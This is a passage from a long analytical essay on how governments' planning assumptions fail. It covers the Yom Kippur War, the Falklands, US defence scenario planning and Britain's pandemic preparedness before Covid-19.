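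The same officers were responsible for the promise and the Concept, so the promise gave less protection against an error in the Concept than it seemed to. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the Concept was wrong and Egypt would attack, and that analysts normally miss one attack in ten. If the two errors were independent, the chance of a surprise attack would be 1%. But when the Concept is wrong, analysts who believe in it will explain away Egypt's preparations. If that makes them miss nine attacks in ten, the chance rises to 9%.

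### Would writing it down have helped?

The Concept seems to have been more a habit of reasoning inside one department than a paper that ministries had agreed on. Zeira, who had been in his post for only a year, inherited the Concept from his predecessors. Brigadier-General Arye Shalev, who had run the research department since 1967, testified that he was willing to reconsider it from time to time, but the commission read his department's papers and found that his assessments had never departed from it.

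Some writers doubt that the Concept explains so much. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that documents from the period disprove this explanation. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, attributed Western analysts' failure to culture, saying they could not understand Arabs "starting an unwinnable war to restore self-respect". Rezk's *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'* also challenges that account. The commission had also limited its inquiry in a way that made it likely to blame the intelligence. It considered only the direct responsibility of ministers, cleared the defence minister and the prime minister on that basis, and recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and the chief of staff, David Elazar. The public did not accept this limit on ministers' responsibility, and Israel State Archives' *The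 Demand to Investigate the Yom Kippur War* records that the report led to the prime minister's resignation and the fall of the government.

A written Concept would have been easier to challenge if it had included its reasons. Readers told only that "Egypt will not attack without more aircraft" would tend to count aircraft. If the sentence had continued "because it wants all of Sinai back and cannot take it under Israeli air attack", they might have asked what Egypt would do if it wanted less. The reasons would also have given them a useful *signpost*, an observable event, named in advance, that shows an assumption is failing. Here the signpost would have been any sign that Sadat had lowered his aims.

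But a cabinet-approved paper might also have made the Concept harder to challenge, because the officer who received a reprimand would have been contradicting the government as well as his superiors. Britain's Ten Year Rule was written down, and it still survived the warnings of 1931. The Falklands case is a better test, because the British had written down both the belief and the condition under which it would fail.

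### Nicoll's six errors

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), where the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the main ministries agree assessments, also had failures. The historian Michael Goodman describes one from 1968 in Engelsberg Ideas' *The Joint Intelligence Committee*. Soviet-bloc troops gathered around Czechoslovakia that summer, ostensibly for exercises, while its government was liberalising. The JIC thought an invasion unlikely because the worldwide reaction would be too damaging for Moscow. On 17 August the Soviet leaders decided to invade. The invasion began on the evening of the 20th, and a quarter of a million troops crossed the border within hours. The Ministry of Defence later concluded that the military evidence alone would have suggested something more than an exercise. The analysts had discounted that evidence because of their beliefs about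 Soviet politics.

In 1980, after failures like this, the government asked Douglas Nicoll, a Bletchley Park codebreaker who had risen to deputy director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to study how well British intelligence had predicted and followed acts of aggression abroad. He examined seven cases in detail. The Independent's *Douglas Nicoll* lists the Egyptian attack of 1973 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 among them. His report, which Dover and Goodman's *Learning from the Secret Past* dates to November 1981, identified six traps for analysts.

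| Nicoll's term | The mistake |
|---|---|
| Mirror-imaging | Expecting an adversary to act as Britain would in the same situation |
| Transferred judgement | Expecting an adversary to weigh up the military balance, and its chances of winning, as Britain would |
| Perseveration | Letting an early judgement shape later ones even after contrary evidence arrives |
| War as a deliberate act | Forgetting that countries do not simply slide into war and that somebody has to decide to start one |
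| Coverage | Trying to assess a country on which the agencies collect little because it has a low priority |
| Deception | Underestimating an adversary's efforts to mislead |

The JIC's reasoning in 1968 was mirror-imaging, since a British government would have cared a great deal about world opinion. The Concept is closer to transferred judgement. Israeli analysts thought Egypt would lose a war without better aircraft, and assumed Sadat would reach the same conclusion and stay at peace.

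Nicoll borrowed the term "perseveration" from psychology. He compared it to learning a wrong telephone number, which makes it very hard to learn the right one.

He also recommended more staff to look for threats. The JIC discussed his report on 4 March 1982, declared itself "alert to the lessons to be learnt", and decided that it did not need the extra staff. Over the following weeks, according to a list of its minutes on the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's website, it considered how to release the report to allies and whether to produce a less secret summary. The minutes for 1 April, the day before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, record that the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, thought the report "excellent".

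### The Falklands assessment of July 1981

Britain governed the Falklands, Argentina claimed them, and the two countries had been discussing them since the 1960s. After the 1982 war, a Committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Franks read every JIC assessment on the subject since 1965. Its report, *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), is usually known as the Franks Report.

The JIC circulated its last full assessment before the invasion on 9 July 1981. It judged that Argentina would prefer to gain the islands peacefully and would use force only as a last resort. Argentina would probably start with diplomatic and economic pressure, such as cutting off the islands' flights and fuel, and might then occupy one of the uninhabited dependencies. In the last paragraph, the JIC warned that if Argentina concluded there was no hope of a peaceful transfer of sovereignty, there was a high risk that it would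 use more forcible measures, and it might act "swiftly and without warning". The JIC could not rule out a full-scale invasion in that case.

This was a good paper, which gave a judgement, the condition it depended on, and what might happen if that condition failed. Ministers and officials told Franks that it had influenced their thinking. By early 1982, however, the Foreign Office was working from a simpler version. It believed that Argentina would not seek a confrontation until negotiations broke down, that it would then escalate step by step, and that nothing would happen before the second half of the year. The caveat had largely disappeared through uncertainty absorption, even though many of those involved had read the original.

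Meanwhile, the condition was ceasing to hold. British diplomats thought the only settlement with any chance was "leaseback", under which Britain would give Argentina sovereignty and lease the islands back. In September 1981 the foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, decided against a public campaign for it, and told colleagues that Britain could do little beyond "trying to keep some sort of negotiation going". In October the islanders elected councillors who refused to discuss sovereignty. In January 1982 Argentina demanded a year of serious talks ending in recognition of its claim, and on 1 March it publicly reserved the right to choose another method if the talks failed.

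British decisions were the reason Argentina might lose hope, so much of the best evidence that it might do so was in British files. The Committee of Privy Counsellors doubted that the intelligence staff had given enough weight to how Britain's actions looked from Buenos Aires. The Canadian estimates of the 1950s had a similar gap on American behaviour.

The intelligence staff considered updating the assessment in November, December and January, and each time decided that the July conclusions still held. The JIC's Latin America group met 18 times between July and March without discussing the Falklands. In March the staff began a new assessment, which they wanted to present at a ministerial meeting planned for the 16th, but ministers did not discuss the islands that day and nobody finished the paper. On 31 March the JIC hurriedly wrote a short assessment about South Georgia, a dependency where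 Argentine scrap merchants had landed. It concluded that Argentina did not want to be the first to use force.

The belief in step-by-step escalation worked much like Zeira's promise. If Argentina was going to cut off the flights first, Britain could wait for that before sending ships. A nuclear-powered submarine needed about two weeks to reach the islands and surface ships about three. To have a deterrent force in place by 2 April, Britain would have had to send it by about 5 March. Carrington met his officials that day, and they told him that an earlier government had secretly sent ships in 1977, but did not recommend doing it again. In the end, Argentina skipped the economic measures, and Britain had two days' notice.

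Nicoll's list fits this case unevenly. Perseveration fits very well, and so does coverage, since Britain gave Argentina a low priority, had no satellite photographs of Argentine forces and had nobody following their movements inside the country. Mirror-imaging is more doubtful. British diplomats might have escalated in an orderly way themselves, but they also had evidence that Argentina would, because it had reduced flights and delayed a supply ship earlier in 1981. Transferred judgement hardly applies, because British officials knew that Argentina could take the islands whenever it liked.

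Nicoll's point that wars begin with a decision is correct in this case but would have been of limited use. The ruling junta probably decided to invade at the very end of March, after the landing on South Georgia and riots in Buenos Aires. Franks therefore concluded that nobody could have foreseen the invasion of 2 April, and attached no blame to the government. This is persuasive about the date, but to decide whether to send a submarine, the government needed only a reason to think that the danger had grown, and it had several. Franks's committee came close to saying so when it called the assessment system "too passive in operation".

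The JIC afterwards created a senior post for early warning. In an essay in Engelsberg Ideas, Goodman credits the person in that post with helping to notice in 1983 that the Soviet Union had overreacted to the NATO exercise Able Archer.

### October 2023 and the devil's advocate

Israel made larger changes after 1973. Military Intelligence set up a small unit to argue against the agency's prevailing assessments, a practice known as *devil's advocacy*. The foreign ministry and Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, built up research staffs so that ministers would no longer depend on a single view.

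On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, Hamas broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, classes both attacks as surprises in which Israel had plenty of intelligence but gave more weight to a preconception.

The Israeli military came to a similar view in the inquiries it published in February 2025. Its officers had believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. They had obtained a Hamas plan for a large cross-border attack well beforehand, but thought the group could not carry it out. They also expected intelligence to warn them, so there were few troops on the border. In 1973, too, both the belief about intentions and the promise of warning had failed.

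The reforms did not prevent this. Military Intelligence had its devil's advocates, and a second agency, the domestic security service Shin Bet, also watched Gaza. But if both agencies watched the same quiet border and heard the same reassuring conversations, they could easily share an error of the kind Morris, Shin and Tong described.

The American political scientist Richard Betts explained in 1978 why an official devil's advocate might achieve little. Colleagues know that he disagrees because it is his job, so they can listen politely and carry on. If he objects to everything, they learn to ignore him, and if he objects selectively, he may miss the case that matters. A sincere dissenter is more persuasive but may keep quiet to protect his career.

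The exercise has some support from psychology. A report by the National Academies in the United States notes that people readily find reasons for the explanation they favour, but can also find reasons against it when required to. This is a reason to have the analysts who wrote an assessment list what would prove it wrong, instead of leaving the task to a separate unit. Nobody can say how many errors Israel's unit prevented in the fifty years between the two attacks, because nobody holds an inquiry into an error that analysts corrected in a draft.

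### The case that surprise is unavoidable

Betts argued more broadly that intelligence failures are inevitable and that most attempts to prevent them create other problems. For example, analysts can miss fewer attacks by issuing warnings more often, but governments then have to deal with more false alarms.

Suppose a country faces one attack in ten years. Its analysts would detect the preparations nine times in ten, and they have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in any quiet month. Over the ten years they will raise about six false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. Although the analysts are excellent, any particular alarm has only about a 13% chance of being right. Mobilising every time is worthwhile if a surprise attack would do nearly eight times as much harm as a mobilisation. That was surely true for Israel in 1973, but a government that has mobilised six times for nothing may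 not repeat the calculation.

Israel had a similar experience in the spring of 1973, when Elazar prepared for a war that Zeira considered unlikely. No war came, which strengthened Zeira's position when the two men faced the same question in October.

A correct warning can also look like a false alarm. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* cites a study of 162 cases in which an attacker had set a date. About 44% of the attacks were late, mostly because of weather or unfinished preparations, and 5% were early. An analyst who correctly reported the planned date would have seemed wrong almost half the time. An attacker may also postpone because the warning led the defender to mobilise, and the analyst then gets no credit for it.

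Hindsight makes these failures hard to judge. Someone who knows that Egypt attacked can pick out the reports that pointed to it and forget the ones that pointed elsewhere. Franks tried to guard against this by asking witnesses, including journalists and islanders, whether they had thought an invasion likely at the beginning of April, and all of them said no. Studies of failures also seldom show how often the same reasoning gave the right answer. When the JIC reviewed its assessments of communist intentions in 1951, it counted 33 that were right, or at least not yet wrong, and three that were wrong. But a committee can be right most of the time simply by predicting that nothing will happen, and one of the three errors was the judgement that China would stay out of the Korean War.

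The Korean case also suggests that Betts's argument has limits. The JIC had reasoned that China would not dare to risk war with the United Nations. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, recalls that American analysts who tracked physical preparations had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention, though hardly anyone believed them. Grabo spent three decades as a warning analyst in Washington. In the foreword to her book, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency writes that accurate warning has most often come from a minority and not from a consensus. (Minorities have presumably also produced most of the false alarms.)

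Governments sometimes read an adversary's intentions correctly. In early 2022 the United States predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and tracked the troop movements very precisely. But many American officials then misjudged how hard the Ukrainians would fight, as White points out in *Blind Spots* (2024). White does not expect better analytical methods to prevent such errors, because intelligence agencies mostly study what their customers ask about, and few had asked about Ukraine's will to fight.

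If surprise is always possible, a government needs plans that do not depend on warning. The Agranat Commission thought Elazar should have called up some of the reserves at the beginning of the week, simply to keep Israel's forces in proportion to the armies facing them. It also thought he should have ordered a much larger call-up by Friday morning, even if nobody yet knew what Egypt and Syria intended.

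## From one threat to many scenarios: United States defence planning since 1992

During the Cold War, American planners argued about Soviet intentions but seldom had to ask which country to prepare for. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, while the Pentagon was preparing budget guidance for fiscal years 1994 to 1999. Without a main adversary, planners also had no obvious basis for assuming when a war might start or how much warning they would have.

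American defence planners replaced the single threat with a set of scenarios. *Defense Planning Guidance, FY 1994-1999* (1992) told the armed services what to plan for. Its April draft begins with the "fundamentally new situation" that the Soviet collapse had created. The scenarios were in an annex, which the government did not release in full until 2023. The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, summarises the annex in *Defense Planning Guidance, 1994-1999*. The annex described the scenarios as illustrative, not predictive. Each combined a plausible regional threat with military objectives that American forces could achieve. Planners were to use them to check whether the forces had enough combat power, transport and supplies.

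Seven scenarios leaked in February 1992. The Christian Science Monitor's *Paper Threats, Real Dollars* lists most of them, including a coup in the Philippines that endangered 5,000 Americans, a new Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, a North Korean attack on the South and a Russian attack on Lithuania. The newspaper thought their purpose was to justify spending. A draft of the guidance itself leaked in March. The National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008) recounts the controversy over the draft's aim to "prevent the reemergence of a new rival". The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, signed the guidance in May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Maps Post-Cold War Defense Plans* (1992), it ordered the services to prepare for major wars in two regions at once.

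The variety of scenarios did not last. Fitzsimmons (2019), in the U.S. Army War College's *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon*, writes that by 2002 the services' requirements rested mostly on one pair of wars, against Iraq and North Korea. Meanwhile, American troops had gone to Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo. Troxell, an army colonel, defended the two-war framework as a logical way to organise planning for a country with global interests, and thought it flexible enough to be adjusted.

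### A ten-year rule for the United States

In July 2001 the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Ten-Year Rule for Defense Planning* asked whether the United States should copy Britain's rule of 1919. American strategists had never liked the idea. It was out of the question during the Cold War, and a decade after that war ended the services still cared most about readiness. The article objected that few people had asked whether the enemies the services were ready to fight resembled those they would face later.

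The argument for such a rule is that military readiness is short-lived. Fuel and training hours bought in 2001 would not help in 2011, but research on new weapons might. Churchill defended the British rule on similar grounds. *A Strategy for a Long Peace*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, also recommended that the United States transform its forces while it was still dominant, because periods of dominance seldom last.

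The attacks of 11 September came two months after the article. If the United States had adopted the British assumption in July 2001, it would have been right to expect no great war, since it fought no great power in the next ten years. But the assumption that it needed no expeditionary force would have proved wrong within three months, when American forces went into Afghanistan, and again, at much greater expense, in Iraq in 2003.

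### From a scenario to a budget line

Donald Rumsfeld, who became defence secretary in 2001, complained instead that during the 1990s each service had used its own scenarios and data, which tended to support the forces it already wanted. If the navy asked for ships and the air force for fighters, Rumsfeld had no objective way to choose, because the discussion stalled over their assumptions. This account comes from *Defense Strategy* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

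In December 2002 the Pentagon therefore set up a common process, later renamed Support for Strategic Analysis (SSA). Three offices each wrote one of its products, which the services used to work out their *force structure*. *What is 'Force Structure'?* (Galvin and Bradford, 2021) defines this as the people, equipment and infrastructure that the military has or could generate when needed.

The table follows an invented scenario through the process. CAPE (Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation) is the defence secretary's own analysis office.

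| Step | Who does it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning scenario | Policy office | A neighbour invades an American ally, whose main port stays open |
| Concept of operations | Joint Staff | Twelve brigades land at the port and drive the invader back |
| Detailed view | CAPE | Eight brigades are armoured and four are infantry |
| Force requirement | Army | Every two brigades need one fuel company, so six companies |
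| Gap | Army | It has five companies and needs one more |
| Budget line | Army, then the defence secretary, the White House and Congress | $30 million a year for one company |

The army uses ratios like this, which it calls rules of allocation. The navy works out what it needs for peacetime operations and for the most demanding war scenario, and bases its shipbuilding goals on whichever is larger.

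If the port were closed and the fuel had to travel twice as far from another one, every two brigades would need two companies. The army would then need twelve, the gap would be seven, and the budget line would rise from $30 million to $210 million. A member of Congress reading the budget would see a request for seven fuel companies, with no mention of the port.

In *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019) name warning time and the number of simultaneous wars among the assumptions that can change requirements enormously. They also found that it often took 18 to 24 months to get from a new scenario to the start of detailed campaign analysis.

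Planners could also use the war plans of the regional commands. *Why War Plans, Really?* (Gleckler, 2015) explains that a war plan covers a war that could start within about two years, using the forces available now. An SSA scenario instead uses the forces that should exist at the end of the five-year budget programme, against an adversary projected to the same date. Working groups on future strategy still tended to prefer the war plans because the defence secretary had reviewed them. A service could then defend a future weapon by saying that the war plan required it, which made the plan harder to change. Some groups added two war plans together to estimate the needs of a double war, although each had been written as if the other war were not happening.

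### How the starting points hardened

The SSA products were supposed to be starting points for analysts to vary, but Fitzsimmons found that they were too often treated as final. He drew on his own work on the process as a Pentagon staff member and consultant, on documents, and on unattributed interviews with more than a dozen officials.

The first scenarios listed variables and alternative settings for them. In 2005 the policy office removed these lists, partly because analysts had not been using them. The scenarios became shorter but lost the clearest sign that their assumptions could be different. This was a case of uncertainty absorption in which the drafters themselves dropped the caveats.

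The services argued over the remaining assumptions as if they would be permanent. This was sensible, because so little analysis followed that a service that lost an argument over an assumption might not get another chance to change it. The drafting offices settled many disputes by compromise, for example by giving the army and the marines each part of a mission they both wanted.

In 2011 the Pentagon had to find $400 billion in savings over ten years and decide which missions it could still afford. SSA was meant to support such decisions, but the Joint Staff and CAPE, two of the three offices that ran it, based their analyses on war plans and current operations rather than its scenarios. Many senior officials distrusted the scenarios, and the latest sets were too complicated to discuss in a meeting of two dozen people. Fitzsimmons judges that SSA had "not much" influence on the resulting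 strategy and budget.

GAO reached similar conclusions using different methods. Between August 2017 and February 2019, its auditors compared the Pentagon's guidance with the products it had made, examined the services' analyses, and interviewed officials from the three offices and all four services. They found three problems.

- The products were cumbersome and out of date. A detailed view of a single threat had taken one to two years to build and approve. By September 2018 there was no detailed view for any threat.
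- The services seldom tested important assumptions or strayed far from the forces they already planned to have. Officials said the services had used their part in the drafting to get their favourite forces into the starting points. All four tended to assume that their units would be highly ready for war, although they expected to need four years or more to restore readiness.
- Nobody compared the services' proposals with one another, so the common scenarios had not solved Rumsfeld's problem.

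The auditors also found an analysis that shows what the services were missing. The air force compared different rates of buying F-35 fighters and concluded that it could reduce risk by keeping the rate steady, instead of raising it, and spending the savings on munitions.

Both studies rely heavily on officials' descriptions of their own and rival offices. The Pentagon told GAO that SSA had been poorly implemented but was not fundamentally unsound, and that the services routinely tested assumptions for internal use. Fitzsimmons also credits the process with giving analysts shared data and working relationships and, for about a decade, widening the range of wars they studied.

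It is also unclear whether rigid scenarios did much damage to the force itself, since they may have had too little influence, much like the Ten Year Rule before 1924. Cohen (2018), in *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews*, examined the major American reviews from 1989 to 2014 and concluded that budget cuts drove decisions more than world events did. A Pentagon memorandum of 2016, which GAO cites, likewise attributed the large shifts in spending since the Cold War to wars and budget cuts, not to SSA.

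### What came after

SSA broke down gradually. CAPE stopped building detailed views in 2012, and the Joint Staff stopped writing concepts of operations for it in 2015 and retired the old ones in March 2018. The services still needed a basis for their budgets, so they kept using the old products and updated them separately. As a result, their analyses were no longer comparable, which had been the original problem in 2002.

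In 2018 the three offices began a "blank slate" review. The Joint Staff wanted to do without a separate process and let each office carry out its own legal duties, but other officials objected that this would leave nobody responsible for a common starting point. GAO recommended that the Pentagon update the products, require the services to test alternatives, and find a way to compare their analyses. The Pentagon agreed to all three and said that a new initiative, the Defense Planning and Analysis Community, had begun the work. In Inside Defense's *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*, former Pentagon analysts said that tension between civilian offices and the Joint Staff had often contributed to gridlock.

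### Assumption-Based Planning

Another way to deal with uncertainty is to start from an existing plan and ask what could make it fail. James Dewar and three colleagues at RAND developed this method for the US Army and published it in 1993 as *Assumption-Based Planning*. The method's five steps can be applied to the plan to land twelve brigades at the ally's port.

Planners first list the plan's assumptions and pick out the "load-bearing" ones, those that would force significant changes to the plan if they were false. They then ask which of these are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them fail during the plan's ten-year life.

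| Assumption | Would the plan have to change if it were false? | Could it fail within ten years? |
|---|---|---|
| The port stays open | Yes | Yes, the neighbour is working on longer-range missiles |
| The port stays free of ice | Yes | No, the water is too warm |
| The invasion comes in summer | No, the brigades have winter equipment | Yes |

Only the first assumption needs more work. The third step is to name signposts. The port is 280 kilometres from the border and the neighbour's missiles have a range of 200 kilometres, so a test flight of more than 280 kilometres would be a good signpost.

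The fourth step is to choose *shaping actions*, which make the assumption less likely to fail. The United States could help the ally put air defences around the port, or try to negotiate a limit on missile ranges. The fifth step is to choose *hedging actions*, which prepare for the assumption failing, such as enlarging a second port and forming more military fuel supply units.

A hedge can wait for the signpost only if it can be completed before the threat arrives. Suppose the neighbour needs three years to get from a first long-range test to missiles in service. Reserve fuel companies take two years to raise, so the army can wait for the test. Enlarging the second port takes five years, so work that began after the test would finish at least two years too late. To have the port ready in time, the government has to start before there is any sign of trouble.

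Planners can use this method without agreeing on what the future will look like, and the result is short enough for a minister to read. But they can only test the assumptions they notice. Israeli analysts in 1973 could have listed "Egypt lacks the aircraft" and still missed their belief that Sadat wanted all of Sinai back. The method also doesn't estimate how likely an assumption is to fail, so planners can't use it to determine how much a hedge is worth. Somebody also has to act when the signpost appears, which British ministers failed to do in 1931.

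The Pentagon does not seem to have learned the lesson. Twenty-six years after Dewar's report, Mazarr and colleagues wrote that many of the Pentagon's processes were still not very good at identifying assumptions or testing them rigorously.

### One assumption or many

Suppose a country can spend its money on tanks or on a mixture of tanks, ships and air defences. The table gives its chance of success in three possible wars.

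| | Land invasion | Blockade | Missile attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks only | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Mixed force | 70% | 60% | 60% |

Planners who consider only a land invasion will buy tanks, but if all three wars are equally likely, the mixed force succeeds 63% of the time and the tanks 43%. This is the best argument for using many scenarios, because the first column alone does not show the weakness of the tank plan. However, tanks are the better choice if the chance that a war would be a land invasion is above two thirds, so a government with good reason to expect one kind of war lowers its chance of success by preparing for all of them.

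Planning from scenarios also becomes more expensive when each service can choose its own. The army will cite the land invasion, the navy the blockade and the air force the missile attack, and each can argue that it needs most of the budget. CSBA found something similar in the four major defence reviews after 1993. Each review added scenarios that the services had to consider, and the services used them to justify existing programmes.

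The political scientist Arnold Kanter, whose work Fitzsimmons discusses, noticed the same effect in the defence planning of the 1950s and 1960s. Eisenhower's strategy relied on nuclear weapons, so anyone who wanted more conventional forces had to attack the strategy itself. Kennedy's "flexible response" called for a wide range of options, and every service could claim that its favourite programme provided one. His defence secretary had to refute these claims one by one.

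A compromise is to plan with a few scenarios and test with many. Mazarr and colleagues propose a small team that would constantly produce rough scenarios and pass on only the most important for full analysis. Fitzsimmons would keep detailed common scenarios for designing weapons and budgets, and let strategists invent others as needed without every office's approval. This seems right because a rough test can reveal that a plan depends on one port, and the army still needs a single number of fuel companies for its budget.

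American strategy has moved back towards planning for a single scenario. In March 2025 *The Washington Post* reported on interim guidance from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The guidance made preventing a Chinese seizure of Taiwan, while defending the American homeland, the Pentagon's "sole pacing scenario", the one against which it measures its forces. The public National Defense Strategy of January 2026 puts defending the homeland first and deterring China second. It does not name Taiwan, but it calls for a strong defence along the chain of islands that includes it. The strategy acknowledges that several adversaries might act at once, and relies mainly on allies to do more in their own regions if that happens.

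The choice gives the services a common problem, which many officials associate with 2027. It also makes the plan depend on allies being able to handle a war in Europe or Korea with less American help. The plan would need major changes if that assumption failed, as it plausibly could, so Dewar's method would call for signposts and a hedge. The US Army has the most to gain from pointing out this weakness, because it would probably play a smaller part than the navy or air force in a war over an island.

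## Common assumptions for civil emergencies: Britain and the pandemic

American defence planners wrote many scenarios but came to rely on a single pair of wars. In the years before Covid-19, Britain's emergency planners worked from a list of some 80 kinds of emergency, according to the UK government's *National risk register of civil emergencies chapter 3 methodology*. Only one, influenza, was a disease that could make half the country ill.

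In 2019 the Cabinet Office merged this list with a separate assessment of wider security risks to make the National Security Risk Assessment. The assessment is secret, but since 2008 the government has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The 2026 edition has 95 entries, from floods and power cuts to attacks on a NATO ally.

### How a risk gets its score

Each risk belongs to one department, which describes a reasonable worst case for it. According to an internal method paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, every department must supply one because the government might otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

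The department then estimates the chance that this worst case will happen at least once in the next five years. The likelihood score goes from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%), and each step is about five times as likely as the one below it. The department also scores the harm on seven scales, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, which are combined into one impact score.

Hostile acts need a different method, because the attacker chooses whether and when to act. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), assessors weigh an attacker's intent against its capability and the vulnerability of its targets, and turn the result into a percentage. They look only two years ahead, because such threats can change quickly.

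The Cabinet Office scores the likelihood of hostile acts over two years and of other risks, such as floods, over five. It treats the scores as comparable and plots them on the same chart, which makes hostile acts look less likely than they are. An attack with a 3% chance of happening within two years scores 3. If the danger stayed the same, the chance over five years would be about 7%, and a flood with that chance scores 4.

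The scores help ministers decide which risks to worry about, but hospitals and county councils need to know what to prepare. Many emergencies have the same consequences, so the government also issues common figures for them, called the National Resilience Planning Assumptions. Suppose a flood would drive 40,000 people from their homes, a chemical accident 15,000 and a water supply failure 60,000. Planners who can shelter 60,000 can cope with any one of the three without knowing which is coming. In 2026 officials checked 23 response capabilities against these figures.

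This saves a lot of work, but the common figures cover only what the scenarios call for. If no scenario calls for testing a million people for a virus, the figures will not include it, and nobody will notice that the country cannot do it.

### Two diseases on the list

Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19. Her *Module 1 report* (2024) sets out what planners assumed about disease in three editions of the assessment.

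| Edition | Influenza: people ill | Influenza: deaths | New disease: people ill | New disease: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Half the population | 750,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 30 million | 750,000 | 2,000–10,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 32.8 million | 820,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

The influenza figures match the assumptions in the government's 2011 pandemic strategy, which were that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die. If 32.8 million people fell ill, 820,000 would die.

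The health department based its whole scenario for a new disease, including the figures, on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 but nobody in Britain. In 2013 an expert committee had advised that another outbreak of this general kind was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The assessment nevertheless gave a figure of 200 deaths, and its readers would not have guessed that the experts had declined to give a number.

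The two scenarios also rested on opposite assumptions about what the government could do. The influenza figures did not account for any government response, because its effect would depend on the virus. The 2019 scenario for a new disease assumed that health officials would trace each patient's contacts and stop the outbreak while it was small. Planners had no scenario in which a disease spread widely but the government could slow it with a large enough effort.

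Advice to ministers also left out a caveat about the likelihood of the worst case. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, a briefing note gave him a 3% chance of a pandemic in any year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths. It did not give the chance of that worst case, which must have been lower than 3%, because the 3% referred to any influenza pandemic and the three it was based on killed roughly 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in Britain. A hurried reader would wrongly conclude that there was a 3% chance of 750,000 deaths.

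The 2011 strategy followed from the influenza scenario. It assumed that Britain almost certainly could not contain a new virus, and aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Officials thought they could adapt it to other diseases, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything", and they did not update it before 2020.

### What the exercises found

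The government often tested its plans, but tested the two scenarios separately. In February 2016 Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadlier relative of SARS, that began with three patients and grew to 50 cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them, but not the paper on South Korea or the work on quarantine.

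That October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic causing 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. The exercise began in the seventh week of the simulated outbreak, so participants did not practise stopping the virus early on. Even so, the organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

In February 2017 a ministerial committee agreed that officials should consider "more radical measures" to control transmission and plan for pandemics with different characteristics. Officials set up a board to carry out the work but left both tasks out of the board's plan. The committee did not meet again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

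Many of the people who would have had to act on the findings did not know about them. Only 8 of the 42 local emergency forums took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. It learned in the autumn of 2022 that Alice had taken place.

### 2020

The death toll from Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios. By June 2023 the disease had contributed to more than 225,000 deaths in Britain, over a thousand times the figure for a new disease and a little over a quarter of the figure for influenza. The influenza figure assumed no countermeasures, whereas Britain had lockdowns and then vaccines, so the second comparison is misleading. Hallett's report puts the death rate among infected people at 0.67% to 1.18%. At those rates, between about 400,000 and 710,000 people would have died if 90%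 of the population had caught the virus. The influenza planners' estimate of the scale of the disaster was therefore fairly close, but their strategy was to manage the deaths.

Ministers were not willing to do that once the deaths were real. They effectively abandoned the strategy, and on 23 March 2020 they ordered people to stay at home without a plan for doing so. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that there were no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve. Nobody had assessed the side effects in advance, and national output fell by 25% between February and April. Officials had to build mass testing and contact tracing from nothing, because the existing system was meant for a few hundred cases.

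South Korea and Taiwan had prepared for another coronavirus after MERS and SARS. Both expanded testing quickly and isolated people who might be infectious. Their example is the best evidence that a different planning assumption would have helped. However, the two countries also differed from Britain in other ways, and Hallett's report says only that their experience may hold lessons.

Hancock told the inquiry that planning for the wrong virus was a smaller mistake than assuming that no virus could be stopped. This argument let him blame his predecessors for the doctrine, but he was probably right. A government that had planned to slow influenza would have needed laboratories, contact tracers and places to isolate people, and it could have used all of them against Covid-19.

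### Why so few people objected

Planners left a large outbreak of a new disease off the list because they assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic. Such an outbreak of a new disease was likely enough to include. In 2014 and 2016 the threshold was a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years, and coronaviruses had already caused three serious outbreaks since 2002. But experts across the Western world agreed that influenza was the greatest danger, and it was easy to start treating it as the only one.

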